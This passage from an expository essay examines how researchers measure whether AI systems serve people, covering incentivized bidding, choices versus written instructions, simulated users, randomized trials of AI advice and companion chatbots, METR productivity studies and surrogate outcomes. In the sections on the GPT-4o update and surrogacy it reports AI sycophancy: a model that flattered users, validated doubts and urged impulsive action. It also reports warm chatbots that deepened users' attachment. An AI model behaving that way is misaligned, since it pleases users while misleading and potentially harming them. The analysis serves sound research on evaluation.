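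Several recent experiments have found no significant difference between real and hypothetical answers, and some economists now ask whether payment is worth the expense. Fitzgerald replies that most of these experiments test the wrong thing, because they compare average answers with and without stakes, while modern experiments usually aim to measure the effect of some change. Suppose people value a plain-spoken AI assistant at $4, whether or not they have to pay. They say they would pay $7 for a more flattering one but would really pay $5. An experiment that tested only the plain-spoken assistant would find no hypothetical bias, even though hypothetical answers would put the value of the added flattery at $3 instead of $1. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and something else, and found that the bias in average answers often differed from the bias in the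 measured effect, sometimes even in direction. Anyone who uses people's choices to compare two AI systems faces the same problem.

### A bid that is best when it is honest

A choice between two things shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. To measure strength in money, a researcher could offer to sell her an item and ask for the highest price she would pay. But if she then has to pay whatever she named, she will name less than the item is worth to her, since otherwise she gains nothing from the deal. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a solution in 1964. In the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, she makes a bid and a random draw then sets the price. She buys the item at that price if her bid is at least as high, and otherwise gets nothing and pays nothing.

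Suppose the item is worth $6 to her and the price can be anything from $0 to $10. Her bid determines whether she buys, but not how much she pays. The table shows what she gains from three bids at four prices.

| Drawn price | Bid of $4 | Bid of $6 | Bid of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | gains $3 | gains $3 | gains $3 |
| $5 | gains nothing | gains $1 | gains $1 |
| $7 | gains nothing | gains nothing | loses $1 |
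| $9 | gains nothing | gains nothing | gains nothing |

If she bids $4, she misses a bargain whenever the price falls between $4 and $6. If she bids $8, she overpays whenever it falls between $6 and $8. At any other price, both bids have the same result as a bid of $6. Bidding anything but $6 can therefore make her worse off but never better off, however she feels about risk and whatever price she expects.

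The average loss is easy to work out if all prices are equally likely. Someone who values the item at v and bids b gains, on average,

(1/10) × ∫₀ᵇ (v − p) dp = (vb − b²/2) / 10 = (v² − (b − v)²) / 20.

This is largest when b = v. With v = 6, it comes to $1.80 for a bid of $6 and $1.60 for a bid of $4 or $8. The incentive to bid accurately is weak. A bid that is off by $2 costs 20 cents on average, and one that is off by $1 costs 5 cents, so bidders who are careless or have misunderstood the rules lose little.

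A bid is more informative than a yes or no. If an AI predicts that a shopper values an item at $9 and she bids $6, the prediction is $3 too high. An offer to sell her the item for $5 would not have revealed the error, because she would accept at either value.

### Paying for one decision out of many

Researchers need many choices from a person to test predictions about her, and carrying out all of them would be expensive. It would also let one choice affect another, because someone who has just won $50 may take risks that she would otherwise avoid. Experimenters therefore often collect all the choices, then carry out one at random. Any choice could be the one carried out, so she has a reason to make each as though it were the only one. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a version for shopping experiments, in which a person picks from many sets of products and one of her picks becomes binding.

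This reasoning assumes that people consider each choice separately instead of treating the whole session as one large gamble. With 13 choices, each also has only a one-in-13 chance of mattering, which weakens the incentive.

### Choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang used random payment to find out whether an AI learns more about people from their choices or from their own descriptions of what they want. They excluded 29 of the 296 American adults who completed the experiment, leaving 267. Of those excluded, 23 had pasted text into their instructions and six had written useless instructions (one wrote only "select A").

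Each subject first made 13 choices between two lotteries. The better lottery was fairly obvious in two of the pairs, and five pairs were harder. The other six tested for inconsistencies that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. In one pair, for example, a subject could have a prize for certain or an 80% chance of a larger prize. Another pair offered a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. Both chances are a quarter of those in the first pair, and according to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, this should not change which lottery a person prefers. But many people choose the certain prize in the first pair and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

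The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Ellis and Huang gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Both copies then predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs that closely resembled the old ones.

A random draw selected one of four sets of decisions to determine the bonus: the subject's own 13 new choices, those each of the two AIs made for her, and those of whichever AI she had picked to act for her. The draw also selected one lottery pair within that set, and she received whatever the chosen lottery paid. Vague instructions or a careless choice could therefore cost her money, although each of her new choices had only a 1 in 52 chance of counting. Subjects earned $12 on average, including $5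 for finishing.

The subjects made the new choices without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use those choices to score the AIs. A subject who knew might have tried to make her AI look accurate. If she had written "always take the safer option", she might have followed that rule even when she would rather have gambled. Her instructions would then have seemed to describe her well, but only because she was obeying them.

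The AI with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices correctly, and the AI with the instructions predicted 71%. Random guessing would score 50%, but a copy of Claude with no information about the subject scored 65%. The choices therefore added nine percentage points, and the instructions added six. The three-point difference is statistically clear, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Ellis and Huang did not have subjects repeat identical choices, so it's hard to tell how far 74% is from the best possible score.

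Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs or from the pairs that test for inconsistency. Two choices from the easy pairs raised the score only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone chooses the same way on those pairs.

To find out why the instructions did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each subject's preferences in writing, using the 13 choices and the same directions the subjects had received. An AI given these descriptions scored 73%, about the same as the AI given the choices themselves. Words can evidently convey most of the information, and Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to find the right ones. But effort may be part of the explanation, since Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' only 239. The quality of the writer also mattered, as GPT-5.4 scored just 71% with descriptions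 it had written itself.

Choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of subjects, instructions did better for 28%, and the rest were tied. Subjects whose first 13 choices showed none of the inconsistencies were about equally predictable from either. Each inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the AI with the instructions and 2.6 points for the AI with the choices. Someone who always takes the higher average payment can say so in a sentence. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to describe but still show up in what people choose. If so, choices are most useful for the people whose instructions are least reliable. But the argument for random payment is also weakest for these people, because the usual proof that they should treat every choice separately relies on expected utility theory.

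The design also favored choices. The AI that saw them had the subjects' answers to nearly the same questions, while the subjects had to write general rules for pairs of lotteries they had not yet seen. Lotteries also differ only in their prizes and probabilities, whereas a drafted message to a friend can be wrong in many more ways, and two earlier messages might not help an AI much with the next one.

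Leaving out ties, 56% of subjects picked the more accurate AI to act for them, which was not reliably better than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since 82% chose an AI they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who relied on their instructions believed the instructions worked better, but on average their choices did.

People also tend to assume that an AI will choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people made economic decisions and then guessed what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, earning a bonus for close guesses. Their guesses leaned towards their own choices, and those with more experience of AI did no better. This assumption could make people too willing to let any AI decide for them, though it doesn't explain why they prefer the less accurate of two AIs.

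### Survey answers and paid games

An AI that predicts what people say about themselves may still be bad at predicting what they do with money. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games. A language model given each person's interview predicted that person's answers and moves. The participants repeated the survey and games two weeks later, and their consistency served as a ceiling for the model's accuracy.

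Participants knew that one of the five games, chosen at random, would determine a bonus of up to $10. In one game, they divided $5 between themselves and another participant. In another, four players each had $4 and could put some of it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and shared out equally. Players got back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

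The simulations matched people's survey answers 68.9% of the time, while people matched their own answers 81.3% of the time two weeks later, a ratio of 0.85. The corresponding figure for the games was 0.66. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a later version in which the survey figure reached 0.86 once the model had people's other survey answers as well as their interviews, while the games figure stayed at 0.66. The survey figure compares shares of matching answers and the games figure compares correlations, so the size of the gap between them has no clear meaning and isn't strong evidence that money changes behaviour in ways that interviews don't capture.

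In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For the games, they now reported the average distance between predicted and real choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.28 would be $1.40 in the game with $5 to divide. The survey figures below come from a comparison of 200 participants.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the paid games |
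|---|---|---|
| Simulation with demographic facts only | 61% | 0.27 |
| Simulation with interview and survey answers | 73% | 0.29 |
| The average choice of all participants | not reported | 0.28 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 80% | 0.21 |

On the survey, adding what people had said about themselves closed well over half the gap between the demographic version and the test-retest ceiling. It did not improve predictions in the games, where predicting the average for everyone would have worked just as well. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on participants' own answers, which reduced the error to 0.24, but mainly by predicting nearly the same move for everyone. Other recent work has further improved the prediction of survey answers but has not tested paid choices. For instance, Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household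 survey and reached 78.8% accuracy on held-out questions.

Park and colleagues found that the simulations played too much like people who care only about their earnings. They suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how people act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Someone who distrusts self-reports would expect this. But the games differ from the survey in other ways besides payment. Players choose amounts of money and deal with strangers, and in some games the best move depends on what others do. No participant played the same games for imaginary money, so the study can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the games.

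### Bids that buy nothing

Some studies of AI use economists' methods but leave out the real consequences. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) set out to test AI predictions of spending instead of attitudes, arguing that attitude surveys invite idealistic answers. It used data from 522 Koreans who had named the price they would pay for an art exhibition and a concert. Three AI models matched the exact amount in only 4% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up. But both events were imaginary and nobody paid. If these people overstated their prices as others do, a model that correctly predicted what they would really have spent would have been marked wrong.

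Researchers can also easily imitate the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism without selling anything. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, used it to study whether people will pay for attractive writing. In the experiment, 117 participants rated texts by four unnamed AI models. Each participant then chose a model and bid between $0 and $15 for premium access to it, out of a $15 bonus. Karim explained the mechanism to them, but never carried out the purchases or based any payments on the bids. PRISM-X, another AI study, also collected bids without selling a real subscription.

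The derivation above doesn't hold without a sale. A bidder who values access at $6 gets nothing whether they bid $4, $6 or $8. Participants who believed the purchase would go ahead still had a reason to bid honestly, but those who doubted it did not, and the two groups can't be told apart from their bids. Karim therefore describes the bids as "hypothetical or weakly incentivized valuations".

This makes the main result hard to interpret. The average bid was $6.70, and bids were 52 cents higher on average for each extra point that participants gave a model for the beauty of its writing, on a seven-point scale. The standard error was 65 cents, so the data are compatible with anything from a penalty of about 76 cents per point to a premium of about $1.79. Karim concludes that people do not pay extra for style, but warns that the missing incentive may have hidden an effect. Careless bidding could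 have hidden one by adding noise. Fitzgerald's argument implies that the lack of stakes could also have changed how much beauty mattered to the bids, in either direction. A larger sample would reduce the noise but would not fix this second problem.

Real sales need not be expensive. Karim could have drawn one participant in ten at random and completed the purchase only for them. With 117 participants and bids like these, about a dozen people would have been drawn, and five or six of them would have bought subscriptions. But a careless bid, which costs the bidder little even when every sale is real, would have cost only a tenth as much on average.

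## The case for tracking what happens to people

A purchase with real money shows what someone chose at the time, but she can still regret it. When an AI recommends an action, it implicitly predicts that the person will be better off for taking it, and a researcher can check that prediction by following what happens to her. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave her job. Her income, health and working hours a year later are evidence of whether the advice was good. She doesn't have to explain why she wanted to leave or foresee what the next job would be like. Long-run outcomes also include consequences she never noticed or connected with the chatbot.

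Someone still has to decide which outcomes should count, since a person who takes an AI's advice may not want a higher income. Even a well-chosen outcome is weak evidence by itself that the advice helped, because it doesn't show what would have happened without it.

### What a comparison group adds

People often ask for help with their sleep after a run of bad nights. Two weeks later, most of them will be sleeping better whatever the chatbot told them, because unusually bad stretches tend to end. Someone who only compared their sleep before and after would credit the advice with the whole improvement.

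Let Y(1) be how someone fares with the advice and Y(0) how she fares without it. The effect of the advice is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two ever happens. A before-and-after record uses her earlier condition in place of Y(0). Comparing people who took the advice with people who didn't uses other people instead, and the result has two parts:

difference between the groups = average effect on those who took it + (their average Y(0) − the others' average Y(0))

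The part in brackets is *selection bias*. Suppose advice to exercise has no effect on health, but the people who follow it are more energetic and would have rated their health 7 out of 10 anyway, while those who ignore it would have given 6. Comparing the two groups would then show a gain of one point.

Randomization removes this bias. If a coin flip decides who gets the advice, energetic people are equally likely to end up in either group, and with enough participants the part in brackets comes close to zero. The coin flip also balances differences that researchers haven't thought of, and so couldn't have measured and adjusted for.

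### Twenty minutes of personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested everyday advice in this way. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They recruited 2,302 British adults, randomly assigned them to nine conditions, and had them each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight conditions, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These conditions differed in whether the researchers had prompted the model to emphasise safety, whether they had told it to give concrete steps, and whether it could see personal details the participant had supplied. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. Participants answered questions about their mood, sleep, anxiety and general well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and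 two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. Right after the conversation, this group felt slightly worse than the people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference between the groups was −0.02 on the combined score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so the trial detected no lasting benefit from the advice.

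Without a control group, the trial would have seemed to show that the advice worked. Participants who followed the advice on their personal problem improved by 0.11 more than those who did not. In the control group, which received tips about hobbies, the difference between those who followed the tips and those who ignored them was even larger, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better, or that some participants report both because they think the researchers expect it. Following almost any advice may also do people good.

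However, GPT-4o also gave the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. The trial therefore can't show how either kind of conversation compares with no conversation. A general well-being score may also miss whether the advice worked, since someone can do well in a job interview without feeling happier three weeks later. And the scores are still self-reports, though participants only had to say how they felt, not what caused it.

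The conditions that gave the model personal details come closest to testing its predictions about individuals, because the model had more to predict from. People in those conditions followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than others who discussed a personal problem, but they did no better than the people who talked about hobbies.

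An average effect of zero could hide equal numbers of people who were helped and harmed. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this by counting participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had become clearly worse, and found 6% to 8% in every group. This is reassuring about the advice as a whole. But while a trial of this kind can show whether an AI's recommendations are good or bad on average, it can't identify who received bad advice or which predictions were wrong, because nobody knows how any one participant would have fared in another group.

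### A month with a friendlier chatbot

One short conversation may be too little to change anyone's life. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which covered humour, professed feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned each participant to one.

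After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Talking to a relationship-seeking version improved people's mood more, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit faded over the month.

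At the end, the two groups hardly differed in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). They did not differ significantly in social health either (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals are narrow, so a sizeable average benefit or harm is unlikely. But people with the warm versions had become more attached to them. They were sadder when conversations ended, increasingly so over the four weeks, and more interested in having an AI companion in future, even though they felt less understood as time went on.

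A developer who compared the versions by first impressions, or by which one people wanted to keep using, would have chosen a warm one. Only the health measures would have shown that users gained nothing from it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies train their models on overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

The study compares kinds of AI with each other, so it doesn't show whether talking to either kind for a month is better than not talking to one. Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to an AI only once, but they didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so any difference between the groups could come from who signed up.

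### Developers who thought they were faster

Success is easier to define when someone uses an AI for a specific purpose, such as finishing work sooner. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI helped 16 experienced open-source software developers work faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They described each task and estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds.

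The researchers randomized tasks rather than people, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. They also fixed the tasks in advance, which avoided a problem with earlier studies. Those studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which an AI can increase by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

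The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the study predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had made their work 20% shorter.

Developers formed this belief in hindsight, after experiencing the outcome themselves rather than reading a simulation of it. They were wrong because none of them did the same task both with and without AI. Even after finishing a task, a developer knows roughly how long it took with AI, Y(1), but has to imagine how long it would have taken without it, Y(0). The study did rely on developers to report how many hours they had worked on each task, but that is much easier to judge than how many hours AI had saved them.

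The slowdown does not describe current tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and coding tools have improved greatly since then. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) published these estimates that February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
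| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include the possibility that AI makes no difference, but METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the real gains are probably larger. The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks that way. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

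An experiment can miss a large saving if people hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If she holds back the fifth task for fear of having to do it without AI, the experiment finds no saving, because randomization makes the two groups alike only among the tasks that people submit.

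METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR warned that such answers may be too high, citing the gap of about 40 percentage points between what participants believed and what it measured in its first study. METR's own staff, who knew about that gap, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. The survey may well have overestimated the benefits of AI, while METR's experiment at the time probably underestimated them.

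### Participants who disappear

Longer studies lose more participants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and invited them to a second survey about a year later. Only 439 took part. Much of this loss had nothing to do with AI, since about 60% of the original participants had stopped using Prolific, the platform where the researchers had recruited them. But people who had used the chatbots most intensively were less likely to come back, and so were people with higher well-being. The study therefore lost many of the users whom AI companions would be expected to affect most.

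The possible error from dropout is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no outcome. If 37% of participants return, as in this study, and half of them have become happier, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 19%, if nobody who left became happier, to 81%, if everybody did. With the 95% who returned in the advice trial, the range would be only 47.5% to 52.5%. The truth is seldom at either extreme, and researchers can narrow the range with assumptions about who leaves. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction based on each person's estimated chance of returning, but they acknowledge that it can't eliminate bias from factors they didn't observe.

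Their study also lacked random assignment. People who engaged more with AI companions at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, even after adjustment for their well-being a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots displaced human company. But chatbot use, time with others and later well-being were all measured in the second survey, so people may equally have turned to chatbots because they had become lonely or unhappy. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. Tracking people for a year therefore left the direction of cause and effect almost as uncertain as a single survey would have.

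### One piece of advice among many causes

Even if everyone returned, a single piece of advice would usually be a small influence on a year of someone's life. Small effects require large studies. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

16 / d² people in each group

to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, while one of 0.05 requires 6,400. A company with millions of users can find that many, but it would need a separate experiment for each kind of advice it wanted to test. Luettgau and colleagues did not try to separate one suggestion from another. They randomized the subject of the conversation and the model's instructions, and the result applies to everything the model said.

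Testing predictions about one person is harder still. METR could learn something about each developer because programming tasks recur, so each task can be randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The same method could work when an AI plans someone's meals or schedules her meetings, but not for a message to an ex, because she sends it only once.

The results also arrive late. The advice trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, the participants talked to it in July 2025, and the findings came out that November. METR's first result was out of date before the organisation could get a reliable second one. Developers who release new models every few months therefore look for something they can measure sooner.

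### Simulated customers who keep talking

One substitute is a language model that plays the user. Many developers already test AI agents on simulated users, and the RLHS method uses them to predict what would follow from an assistant's advice. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared such simulations with what real people did. The data came from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent talks to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

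Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half with customers who later paid, and picked up to three points in each. At each point, a language model received the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote what the customer might say next. In a separate step, a language model rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Chen used the payment records to sort the conversations and never had the simulator predict who would pay.

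The simulated messages were on average 0.40 points too keen for customers who did not buy, but only 0.09 points too keen for those who did. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and seemed to be considering a purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. This made the sales agent's tactics look more effective than they were. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones.

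Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This removed nearly all of the average error, but the simulated customers were now 0.10 too keen compared with non-buyers and 0.19 too reluctant compared with buyers. Chen takes the remaining gap as proof that the simulator can't tell who will walk away, but even a perfect simulator could show the same kind of gap. Suppose several conversations are identical up to some point, when half the customers say they are busy and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and then pay. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, so it would look too keen next to the non-buyers and too reluctant next to the buyers, although it had the odds right. Real customers know things about their own intentions that the conversation hasn't yet revealed. The simulated customers' excessive interest on average is stronger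 evidence against them, and in this case a change to the prompt largely corrected it. But Chen could measure the error only because the company had a record of real customers to compare them with.

### Predicting long-run effects from short-run ones

The other common substitute is an early measurement of real people. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when this works. Their method combines two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to have long-run results, so it contains only short-run outcomes S, such as employment in the first few months after job training. The other is an older record of people whose short-run outcomes S and long-run outcome Y are both known. From the older record, researchers calculate the *surrogate index*, the long-run outcome they would expect for someone with given short-run outcomes and background characteristics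 X:

μ(s, x) = average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and estimate the long-run effect as the treated group's average minus the control group's.

Suppose a new version of an assistant raises the share of users who come back the following week by 4 percentage points. If past users who came back were 10 percentage points more likely to be doing well a year later, the index predicts that the share of users doing well after a year will rise by 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points.

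The key assumption, called *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run ones. Once researchers know someone's short-run outcomes and background, knowing which version of the assistant she used should not improve their prediction of how she will fare. Suppose the new version brings people back by flattering them, and the false beliefs it encourages also lower the share who are doing well by 2 points. The true effect is then 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 points, but the index still shows a gain of 0.4. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the two sets of data alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

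The method also assumes that people in the experiment were assigned to the treatment at random, or as good as random, and that the link between short-run and long-run outcomes is the same in both sets of data. This last assumption is risky for AI, because a link found among users of an older assistant may not hold among users of a new one that behaves differently.

When its assumptions hold, the method can save years of waiting. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in four parts of California. They used three of them to learn how early outcomes related to later employment, then estimated the long-run results in the fourth, Riverside, from outcomes there in the first six quarters. The estimates came close to the effects that researchers had measured over nine years. But earnings and employment a year after training are closely related to later earnings and employment.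 There is no comparable evidence that a thumbs-up or a return visit predicts whether an AI's advice served someone well.

Online platforms have more experience with this problem than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. The experts agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom does harm in the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results.

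The exceptions Sigerson and colleagues list mostly involve quality, pricing or aggressive efforts to make money. Facebook turned off some of its protections against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, people watched 0.5% less than a comparison group after three weeks but more after three months. Flattery by a chatbot resembles these cases, since it pleases people at once and may harm them later. The experiments also measure outcomes that matter to the platforms, such as activity and revenue, and a user can remain active on a service that does her no good. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

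### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025 and later withdrawn, shows what can happen when a developer relies on early measurements. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which "had looked beneficial individually", according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to think this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports, from the same OpenAI account, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

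OpenAI also had warnings before the launch. Some of its testers felt that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, but the company went ahead because users in A/B tests liked it. These tests had comparison groups, which a before-and-after record lacks, but they measured users' reactions too soon.

The episode is weaker evidence that long-run tracking would have prevented the mistake. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, which was too soon for any long-run outcomes to be available. The company learned of the problem from user complaints.

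## The case for improving self-reports instead of bypassing them

The user complaints that alerted OpenAI to its flattering model were self-reports. This suggests that another way to respond to mispredictions is to keep asking people what they want and get better at asking.

The alternatives also depend on self-reports more than they seem to. A hindsight rating is still a person's answer to a question. The trial of GPT-4o's advice and the month-long trial of friendlier chatbots both measured well-being with survey questions about things like anxiety and mood. METR relied on developers to report their own hours. If people's answers were worthless, these results would be too. Only choices with real stakes, and outcomes that someone else records, such as income, can be measured without asking the person anything. Even then, the obvious way to find out whether a person cares about her income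 is to ask her.

### Feelings, forecasts and reasons

Someone who has just sent a message to her ex might say that she feels relieved, that she will be glad next week that she sent it, and that she did it because she wanted closure. The first claim is about a *present experience*, which she only has to notice. The second is about a *future want*, which she has to forecast. The third is about a *cause of her choice*, and to get it right she would have to know what led her to send the message, including influences she may have missed, such as the wording an AI suggested.

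Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, the best-known evidence against introspection, found that people misidentify the causes of their choices, and hypothetical bias is an error in people's forecasts of what they would do. Neither finding shows that people are wrong about how they feel now.

The reason someone gives for a choice can accurately describe their experience even when it misidentifies the cause. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues give the example "I chose this response because it was helpful". This may accurately describe how the answer struck someone, even if it seemed helpful only because it was long. In their data, the reasons people gave for choosing an answer were closely related to how well they thought it did on the quality they named (a standardized association of 0.55), but had almost no relation to measurable features of the text (0.05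 or less). However, participants reported their reasons and impressions together, after the conversation, so they may have kept the two consistent.

Reports of present experience also have problems. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained what they liked about a face they had turned down, so even what people say they like now may be partly invented. An accurate report can also fail to show what someone wants. A user who has just been flattered may truthfully say she is pleased, even if she doesn't want an assistant to flatter her.

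### Asking about qualities and asking about length

People sometimes give wrong answers about their preferences because of how the question is asked. AI products often ask users to describe what they want in broad terms, such as "accurate" or "creative". Chen and colleagues tested how well such statements match the answers people score highly. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which people first rated how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. Participants then had a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four AI models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

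Someone who puts a high priority on factual answers should reward them more than other people do. To check this, Chen and colleagues needed a measure of each quality. They first calculated one from the text. For factual answers, they counted numbers and capitalized words, and for safe answers, they counted phrases expressing caution. In simplified form, their model is

score = conversation average + (β + γ × stated priority) × measured quality + other influences.

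Here β is the average reward participants give the quality, and γ is the extra reward from people who call it a higher priority. If stated priorities were unrelated to what people reward, γ would be zero. Across seven qualities, γ averaged 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the analysis detected no link.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the text measures with the average rating that other participants had given each answer's model for the same quality. The average γ rose to 0.93 points, but it fell to −0.06 when they mismatched the qualities, for instance by pairing a person's priority for safety with a model's reputation for something else. People who said they valued a quality did tend to favor models that others rated highly for it.

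The comparison suggests that the text measures missed what people meant, although the text results alone would suggest that people have little insight into what they want. Participants found longer answers more factual, but they hardly found answers with more numbers and capitalized words any more factual. If poor insight were the whole explanation, a measure closer to people's perceptions should not have helped.

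It may have helped for another reason, though. An average of many people's opinions is less noisy than a word count, and a less noisy measure shows a stronger link whatever people meant. The averages also describe models rather than individual answers, and models with a good reputation for one quality usually had one for the others. Chen and colleagues found that some of the link remained after they removed this general reputation (0.29 points), but they don't regard the question as settled. The link is also weak. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher.

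Both explanations can be true of the same person. She may be right that she values factual answers but not realize that longer answers seem more factual to her. If a developer asks her to rate answers for factuality and trains an AI on the ratings, the AI may learn to write longer answers. It would then be wrong about what she wants, even though she reported her preference correctly.

People did better at describing their preferences about length, a feature they could see directly. The survey had not asked about length, but some participants mentioned it in their written comments on the conversations. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about 5.56 − 6.16 = −0.6 points, or almost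 none. This is an extrapolation, because few people were that consistent. The association also held when Chen and colleagues counted only comments from earlier conversations. By contrast, the relative priorities people had given the seven broad qualities added no detectable information about how they would treat length.

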